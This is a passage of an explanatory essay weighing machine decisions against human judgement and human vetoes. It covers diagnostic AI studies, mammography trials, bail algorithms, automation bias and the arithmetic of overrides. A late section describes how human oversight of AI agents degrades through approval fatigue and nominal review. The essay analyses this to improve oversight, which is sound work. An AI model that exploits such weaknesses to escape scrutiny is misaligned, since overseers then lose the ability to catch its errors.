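Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right. He adds that the contrast between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks. People choose a system's data and purpose, so the dispute is about when they should be involved. He also points out that insisting on human judgement can lead to worse decisions. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The officials who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

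Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. He gives the example of Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. A right to a human decision might have helped her sooner, but it would not have fixed the program, which could go on making the same mistake about people whose reviewers were less careful. Taylor had reason to want both that right and Huq's, which is aimed at fixing the program, and the two are compatible.

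Many governments have nevertheless endorsed some form of human review. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them.

Huq himself would not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where a decision involves "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". In making the second exception, he accepts much of the argument from value judgements. He thinks machines can feasibly make the predictions that courts use in sentencing, but a prediction does not determine what an offender deserves. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court similarly let judges consult a risk score but forbade them to treat it as decisive in judging whether an offender could safely stay in the community. A judge could therefore learn from a machine that the burglar has a 30%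 chance of reoffending, but she would still have to decide whether that justified another year in prison.

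## Do machines decide better or faster than people?

A judge who asks a machine for a burglar's chance of reoffending presumably expects it to predict better than she can. Whether she is right matters to all four views. If machines are much better or faster, people who insist on reasons or on a human decision are asking others to put up with more errors or longer waits, but if the gain is small, there will be few extra errors and little delay.

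Psychologists were comparing experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such studies, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole, and the formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%.

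Most of these formulas were simple enough to work out by hand, so the finding favours machines over unaided judgement but does not support black boxes in particular. Meehl also described the formulas' main weakness, which is that they miss relevant facts outside their inputs. For example, a formula might correctly predict that a certain professor goes to the cinema every Friday, but it will be wrong this week if he has just broken his leg and the formula's inputs don't include that fact.

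### Diagnosis from the written record

Meehl's formulas needed a person to collect the facts. Systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can question a patient and order tests themselves. Four studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in 2026 compared such models with doctors.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Science* paper, describes a test using the records of real emergency patients in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024, and two experienced doctors each listed likely diagnoses from what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, when a doctor first saw the patient, and at admission. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. In the published version, which covers 76 patients, o1 was right or nearly right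 at arrival for 67.1% of them, against 50.0% and 55.3% for the doctors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Those percentages correspond to 51, 38 and 42 patients. The lead shrank as information came in. At admission, the preprint's figures work out at 63 of 79 patients for o1 and 60 for the better doctor.

The patients were real, but the two doctors never met them and had to work from text. A doctor at the bedside also uses images, sounds and nonverbal cues, the researchers told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). One of them, Adam Rodman, doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The preprint also acknowledges that the exact diagnosis often matters less to emergency doctors than deciding how urgent a case is and whether to admit the patient.

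Its claim of superhuman performance in every experiment is too strong. In a set of teaching cases, an earlier version of o1 did not list significantly more of the must-not-miss diagnoses than doctors did. The widest gap came from five written cases about treatment, where the model's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference sources. The doctors' scores came from an older study, and allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. Graders gave points from a prepared list, which may favour a long answer over a good short one.

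MIRA, an AI agent developed mainly in Dresden and Heidelberg, handles a whole emergency visit. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how MIRA's developers recreated more than 500 real cases in a simulated emergency department. A second AI program played the patients and answered from their records. MIRA ran on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. On 311 of the cases, it reached the recorded diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and trainees, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

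The doctors had the same simulated tools as MIRA but could not examine patients. They normally worked in German hospitals, while the cases came from an American database. That database is public, so the models may have seen some of the cases in training. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol notes that the study covered only eight conditions. He also notes that MIRA ordered less extensive scans, which suggests that its accuracy did not come from extra imaging.

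Google's AI system AMIE plans treatment over several visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compares it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented scenarios, with actors playing the patients by text chat. In the 2025 preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, each actor went through a scenario once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. The Decoder reported that AMIE's plan after the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the doctors' plans.

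The doctors could not see, hear or touch the patients, who were played by actors. Graders also judged the plans against British guidelines, and one part of AMIE checks each case against guidelines before it answers. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, said many of AMIE's advantages were in how precise and complete its plans were, and that differences in correctness were less clear. A more complete plan may also mean more tests and appointments, which cost the actors nothing.

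### Rare diseases and the price of tests

Microsoft's MAI-DxO had the largest lead over doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built its test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or machine starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests. Another AI program holds the full case and releases each finding only on request. If the real patient never had the test ordered, the program invents a plausible result. MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading theory and another who vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.

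In the version that *Science* published in October 2026, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of these cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for the doctors, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%.

The doctors did much better when they could look things up. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that doctors without reference materials diagnosed only 22% of the journal cases, and that textbooks and web searches raised their score by 14 points. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors were generalists working alone, whereas specialists often work together on cases this hard.

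The choice of patients also favoured the machine. Doctors who suspect a common illness first will usually be right in their own clinics, but often wrong about cases that a journal chose for their difficulty. Everyone in the test had a disease, so it did not measure how often the machine would diagnose disease in healthy people. The emergency cases were more ordinary, but their diagnoses were less certain. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians who checked 71 of these records corrected the official diagnosis in 13. Such errors make both scores less accurate, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 33 points.

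The preprint by Nori and colleagues also estimated the cost of the tests. Those ordered by doctors cost $2,963 per patient. Those ordered by OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, cost $7,850, and the model diagnosed 78.6% of the cases. With MAI-DxO's five roles, the same model diagnosed 79.9% at a cost of $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184 on its most accurate setting. The extra 5.6 percentage points cost $4,787 more per patient, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis, and someone has to decide whether that is worth paying. The estimates use standard American prices and leave out the discomfort and waiting caused by tests.

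It now seems likely that a machine can outperform doctors when both have only a written record and a list of tests to order. It is unclear how much of that advantage would remain when doctors see patients in person. No patient in these studies was treated on a machine's advice, so the studies could not measure whether following it would have sped recovery or caused harm.

### Breast screening in real care

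The strongest evidence from real care comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program estimated each woman's risk, sent lower-risk scans to one radiologist and higher-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

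| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but there were too few interval cancers to show that AI caused the reduction. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that it was not more than 20% higher, and they succeeded. The cancer news service ecancer nevertheless presented the 12% difference as a reduction caused by AI.

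The gain in sensitivity is better established, but it is hard to know how much it helps the women. Going by the percentages, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, yet only about 11 fewer women in the AI group had an interval cancer. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared after the two years, in which case finding them early could help. Others might never have caused trouble, but sensitivity also improved for invasive cancers, so it is less likely that most of the extra ones were harmless.

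ecancer reports that an earlier analysis found AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That saving depends on having two radiologists read each scan to begin with. American hospitals usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so Katz's plan for New York would remove the only human reading of most scans. MASAI did not test this, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

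A study in Stockholm came closer to testing a machine that decides alone. In 2023 Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported on 55,581 women whose scans were read separately by a machine and two radiologists. The machine's reading alone would have led doctors to 246 cancers, and the two radiologists' readings would have led them to 250. But radiologists discussed every scan that any reader had flagged before they recalled the woman, so they still reviewed the machine's false alarms. The machine also never cleared a woman on its own. ChestLink already clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, but permission to sell such a program doesn't show how its patients fare.

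### What waiting costs

A machine that is no more accurate than a doctor could still save lives if it decided faster and patients get worse while they wait. Stroke is a good test because researchers have measured the harm of delay. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks blood from reaching part of the brain, and the drug alteplase can dissolve the clot. In 2014, Jonathan Emberson and colleagues pooled data from nine trials with 6,756 patients. Among patients who got the drug within three hours of the stroke, about 10 more in every 100 made a good recovery than among similar patients who did not get it. When the drug was given between three and four and a half hours after the stroke, the benefit fell to about 5 in 100.

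A fast decision to treat can also be fatal. In the same trials, 2.7% of treated patients died of bleeding in the brain within a week, compared with 0.4% of the others. The danger is greatest if bleeding caused the stroke, so doctors scan the brain before treating.

These figures allow a rough comparison if we assume that the two groups of patients were treated ninety minutes apart and that the benefit falls steadily over time. Ten minutes spent waiting for a doctor to look at the scan would then deprive about one patient in 200 of a good recovery. A machine that ordered the drug itself would save those ten minutes, but it would need to be nearly as safe as the doctor, because it would do more harm than good if its mistakes gravely injured more than one extra patient in 200.

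Much of the delay in treating a stroke comes from waiting for ambulances, scanners and a free operating room rather than from the doctor's judgement. In a trial at four hospitals around Houston, published in 2023, software checked scans for blocked arteries and alerted the stroke team by phone. It cut the time between a patient's arrival and the start of surgery to remove the clot by about 11 minutes. Doctors still made every decision, so at least some of the gain in speed is possible without ceding decisions to machines.

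Machines might save more time by deciding whom a doctor should see first. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven language models with the doctors who sorted 39,375 patients by urgency at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best models gave the same rating as the doctors in 61.7% of cases. This low figure doesn't necessarily mean the models decided worse. The study treated the doctors' ratings as the right answers, so no model could have scored higher than the doctors. If a doctor wrongly left a sick man in the waiting room, a model that put him first would have been marked wrong.

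### Outcomes that nobody sees

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on several hundred thousand New York City bail cases to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. In 2018 they estimated that it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed dates.

Researchers cannot directly check the program's choice when it would free a man whom the judge jailed, because nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. They could look at released men of the same age with similar charges and records. But the judge may have jailed him because he said in court that he was leaving for Florida. The released men would then be a poor guide to his behaviour, and the program would look better than it is.

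Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing judges. Some are stricter than others, and chance largely determines which defendants each one sees. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The program picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The lenient judge released the other 80, so the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the 80 the strict judge released. In these comparisons, the program chose better than the strict judges.

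This method cannot test the program on people whom even the lenient judges jailed. The headline estimates include such people, so they depend on assumptions about what those people would have done if released. Judges may also care about more than missed court dates. A judge might knowingly release a father who is a poor risk so that his children are not left alone, and a comparison of missed dates would count this as an error. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains held when they considered other aims, including preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities, but no one can check for aims that the courts do not record.

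A bank has the same gap in its knowledge, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Screening researchers can close the gap more easily by following women after a clear result to see whether a cancer appears, as they did in MASAI.

### A trial that would measure the gain

A decisive trial for the invented hospital would randomly assign women to the machine alone, the machine with a radiologist's veto, or radiologists alone. Researchers would follow everyone for several years, including the women who were told they were well. They would record cancers found, advanced cancers, deaths, unnecessary biopsies, waiting times and costs.

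The size of the trial would depend on what the hospital wanted to prove. MASAI was large enough to show that AI did not make the interval cancer rate much worse. That may satisfy a hospital that mainly wants to save its radiologists' time. But if AI really lowers the rate by 12%, a two-group trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

Libnanews reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients, rather than simulated ones, will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent doctors. Comparing assessments cannot show whether patients recover more often. To measure that, a trial of emergency diagnosis would have to let the machine influence care by giving doctors its diagnosis for some patients, chosen at random, and not for others. Later, another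 group could be treated on the machine's decision alone, starting with complaints where a mistake would show up early enough to correct.

The results may come too late for the first hospitals that buy such systems, since Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, expects major deployments in 2027. They may also describe a system that is no longer in use. MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its main result. AMIE ran on a model that Google had already replaced when *Nature* published the study. When the researchers tried a newer model, most of the benefit of AMIE's special design disappeared. A trial would therefore need to set in advance how much a developer may change the system before the hospital has to test it again.

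## Does a human veto make decisions better?

Until results from such trials are available, most hospitals that buy a diagnostic machine will probably keep a doctor who can override it. She can correct the machine's mistakes, but she can also override it when it is right, so her veto improves decisions only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

### The condition for a useful veto

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, the share of its decisions that are right. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she spoils by replacing them with wrong ones. A final decision is right if the machine was right and she left it alone, or if the machine was wrong and she corrected it. Accuracy with the veto is therefore

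a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The veto helps only if this is greater than *a*, which means that (1 − a)c must be greater than aw. Dividing both sides by w(1 − a) gives the condition

c/w > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the machine gives for each wrong one. For a machine with 90% accuracy, this number is nine, so the person has nine times as many chances to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Her veto improves decisions only if her rate of correcting errors is more than nine times her rate of spoiling right answers.

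Suppose a radiologist corrects 40% of the machine's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The first rate is eight times the second. The table shows the results over 10,000 decisions.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors without her | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Errors with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
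| 95% | 500 | 200 | 475 | 775 |

She improves on the 80% machine because it gives only four right answers for every wrong one. She does slight harm with the 90% machine and increases errors by more than half with the 95% machine, although she is equally skilled and careful with all three. In practice her rates would probably change too. A better machine might make subtler errors that she corrects less often, or she might trust it more and overrule fewer of its right answers.

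Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the errors she corrects would have done an average harm of *H*, and the errors she introduces do an average harm of *h*, the veto reduces total harm only if (1 − a)cH is greater than awh. With the 90% machine, her 400 corrections prevent more harm than her 450 new errors cause if *H* is at least 13% larger than *h*.

The opposite can happen in screening. The invented mammogram reader missed 1 cancer among 1,010 women and flagged 100 healthy ones. If a radiologist checks only the flagged scans, she might clear 60 of the healthy women and also 1 of the 9 women whose cancer the machine found. This cuts the errors from 101 to 42 but leaves one more cancer undetected, so her veto is an improvement only if sparing 60 healthy women further tests is worth missing that cancer.

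Waiting for the person can also do harm. In the stroke example, a ten-minute delay deprived about 50 in every 10,000 patients of a good recovery. A doctor who corrected 40% of the machine's errors and spoiled 5% of its right answers would prevent a net 400 errors per 10,000 decisions if the machine were right 80% of the time. That would easily justify the delay if an error is about as bad as a lost recovery. If the machine were right 88% of the time, she would prevent only 40 errors, and the delay would do more harm than her veto prevented.

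### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, a machine alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output.

The effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People did much better with a machine than without one (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If accuracy was all that mattered, it would have been better, on average, to let the more accurate of the two decide alone.

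When people outperformed the machine, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the machine outperformed people, the combination did worse than the machine alone (*g* = −0.54). We would expect this from the override condition, because a more accurate machine leaves people fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to override by mistake.

In one experiment, people had help from a machine that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine, so they must have wrongly rejected at least 4 of its 73 right answers in every 100. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 wrong answers in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling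 when to trust their own judgement.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, an analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They again found that people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but that the combination did worse than the better performer alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

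Results varied widely in both analyses, and many of the participants were students or online workers with little at stake. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. The figures are good evidence against assuming that a veto helps, but they do not show that it would fail in a particular hospital.

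### Doctors with language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

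The trial did not really test a veto, so the 16-point gap does not show that the doctors did worse by overriding GPT-4. The researchers had carefully worded the request they gave GPT-4, while the doctors asked it whatever they liked, so many of them may never have seen the answers that earned 92%. They may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither of these explanations. Goh and colleagues warn against using GPT-4 without a doctor, partly because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case.

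Later trials have been more favourable to combining doctors with AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians planned treatment for five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues customised GPT-4 to work with doctors and tested it as a first and a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with ordinary reference sources, but neither arrangement proved better than the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

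The gain also depends on the doctor's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. When the models gave biased answers, much of the improvement disappeared.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias lowers *c*, the share of the machine's errors that people correct. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They gave the radiologists suggestions that they said came from an AI system, and made some of them wrong on purpose. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

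We can apply the override condition to these figures. The experienced radiologists corrected 46% of errors and changed 18% of right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.6, so their veto would improve only on a machine that was right less than 72% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, both rates were 20%, so their veto would improve only on a machine that was wrong more often than right. However, the test was harsher than ordinary screening. Readers had to choose the exact category, and competent radiologists often disagree by one step on the scale without changing what happens to the patient.

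Training doesn't remove the problem. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the answers one group received, and that group scored significantly lower than the doctors who received sound answers.

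A follow-up preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a partial remedy. Its 72 physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is and a red, amber or green light for each case, which showed the average rating three other language models had given the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

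That result is encouraging, but other machines did part of the checking. If those machines can identify doubtful advice, a hospital could also use their ratings to decide which cases a doctor needs to see.

The effort needed to correct a machine also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A radiologist who can accept a report with one click but must write a paragraph to change it has a similar reason to accept it, especially when she is tired or behind schedule.

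In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), when the machine was wrong, pathologists moved closer to its answer if they were in a hurry. The researchers found no increase in the frequency of automation bias under time pressure, but they put the frequency of its purest form at about 7% and had too few such cases to rule out an effect.

Doctors do not always copy the machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ detectably. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but also suggests that the chatbot made little difference to the doctors' decisions. The trial can't show what they would have done with bad advice.

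### Rejecting or misusing right advice

The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* more often made the opposite error. They were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestion was correct. This distrust raises *w*, because a doctor who keeps her own wrong answer rejects a correct one from the machine.

The largest experiment on this question tested 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed them chest X-rays alone, with the machine's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since most chest diseases have no definitive test.

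The machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their estimates towards those predictions. Seeing a prediction helped when it was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but reduced accuracy when the prediction was uncertain or the radiologist had been confident.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the machine's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined.

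Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of pneumonia, notices a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 60%. The machine also estimates 60%, based on the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 60%. If she counts its estimate as independent evidence, she will go up to 69% and may treat a healthy patient. Agarwal and colleagues show that if she only gave the advice too little weight, she would still be better off with it than without it. Double counting explains how accurate advice can make some of her decisions worse.

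### What only the person knows

A veto is most valuable when the person has relevant information that the machine lacks, such as that a professor has broken his leg. The clinical history in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment was this kind of information. It included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray. The history improved the radiologists' accuracy, whereas the machine's predictions did not.

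This advantage may not last. The machine lacked the history because hospitals find it difficult to share such records for training, and a later system might have access to them. A patient's tone of voice, or a remark made on the way to the scanner, would be harder to include.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether private information helps bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or jailing each defendant, and judges could override it. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled just because she released more people. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they extrapolated from judges who released more defendants.

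The overrides raised pretrial misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and used the defendants' recorded details in a similar way. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and money problems. The less successful judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although this gave them no information about the defendant in front of them.

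A court could therefore improve its results by letting only the best judges override, or by teaching the others what the best ones look for. Angelova and colleagues think training may help but do not test it. Restricting overrides to the best judges would be awkward in practice, because a court needs a long record of a judge's decisions to tell whether she is one of them. The results also don't measure everything a judge might properly care about, although the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

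Recommendations can also influence judges without giving them new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. She thinks the recommendations changed the consequences judges expected from their decisions. For example, a judge who releases a man on the algorithm's advice may expect less criticism if he commits a crime. The judge's veto is then weaker than it looks, because using it exposes her to blame she would otherwise avoid.

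### Sending only some cases to people

In all the arrangements so far, a person looks at every case. The hospital might do better to send her only the cases where the machine is uncertain.

Suppose the machine that is right 90% of the time assigns high confidence to 8,000 of its 10,000 decisions and is right in 97% of those. It is right in 62% of the other 2,000. It therefore makes 240 errors in the high-confidence group and 760 in the low-confidence group. The radiologist still corrects 40% of the machine's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

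| Cases she reviews | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| All 10,000 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
| The 2,000 uncertain ones | 304 | 62 | 758 |

With the same skill and a fifth of the work, she now prevents 242 errors instead of adding 50. She might do even better, because she would have more time for each case and know that each one was doubtful.

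Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental data to work out the best way to assign cases, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. The best plan assigned most patients either to the machine alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction, and rarely to a radiologist with the machine's help. If radiologists could learn to combine the machine's prediction with their own information correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both. However, the researchers calculated the plan from past cases and did not test it in a trial of patient care.

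In their first analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task between people and machines in advance. The results were positive on average, but three experiments are far too few to be conclusive. In the later analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed better results than the others. Those experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the finding is a reason to run trials of selective referral but does not prove that it works.

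The Swedish MASAI trial used a cautious form of selective referral, in which the program decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan. But the trial cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the program, because no group of women had their scans read by the program alone.

Selective referral also depends on the machine reporting low confidence when it might be wrong. A pneumonia model that confidently sent asthmatic patients home would never have referred them to a doctor. A hospital can reduce this danger by sending some groups, such as women with surgical scars, to a person regardless of the machine's confidence. It can also have a radiologist read a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the machine's answer. The sample would catch a common fault fairly quickly but could easily miss a rare one.

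### Oversight in name only

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than having none. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly. The rules also reassure the public. An agency that could not otherwise defend a flawed algorithm can say that an official makes the final decision, then blame the official when something goes wrong. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), Green thinks such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

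Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suited the decision and that the proposed form of oversight worked, and it would have to let the public review the evidence. His argument counts against accepting a veto as a safeguard before it has been tested, but not against a veto that has passed such a test.

Wilson and colleagues compare talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim. They go too far in suggesting that better machines may lead to poorer outcomes. In the first table above, errors with the veto fall from 1,600 to 775 as the machine improves, although the veto compares less favorably with leaving the machine alone.

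A small study shows how easily oversight can become nominal. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The researchers use an account of effective oversight with four requirements: the overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance), and want to do the job properly. A radiologist with a veto but only two seconds per scan can intervene, but probably won't know enough to recognise a problem.

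Supervision is even harder with AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, actions and text faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Many agents pause to ask for permission, but people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Some experienced programmers take an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes the standard tests.

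A person who approves everything has a *c* and a *w* of zero, so she makes decisions neither better nor worse. But she takes up time and gives false reassurance. Mitchell and colleagues want to improve human oversight rather than remove it. They want developers to add pauses at important points and make an agent's actions easier to see, and employers to rotate overseers and teach them to recognise fatigue. They also argue that testing beforehand can't replace supervision, because an agent can act in more ways than anyone could list.

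### Accountability and rare disasters

Defenders of the veto can accept most of this evidence and still want a person to be able to overrule the system. Faas and colleagues' reasons for oversight include accountability and the need for someone to step in when a system breaks down. A patient may want a named doctor to answer for her result, even if that means a few more errors. But a doctor who lacks the time or information to overrule the system would only be there to take the blame.

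Holding decision-makers accountable does not reliably improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing competitive elections became much more likely, just before the election, to follow the algorithm's recommendation to jail high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to deciding as they had before. Voters' attention seems to have made the judges more wary of criticism without making them better at choosing whom to release.

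A better argument for a veto is that average accuracy can hide a rare failure that does enormous damage. A machine that recommends drug doses might misplace a decimal point once in 10,000 decisions and recommend ten times the right amount. A pharmacist who checks every dose might, like the radiologist with the 90% machine, add 50 ordinary errors per 10,000, most of them doses that are slightly too low. If one tenfold overdose is as bad as 100 of these errors, her veto is worth having as long as she catches more than half of the overdoses.

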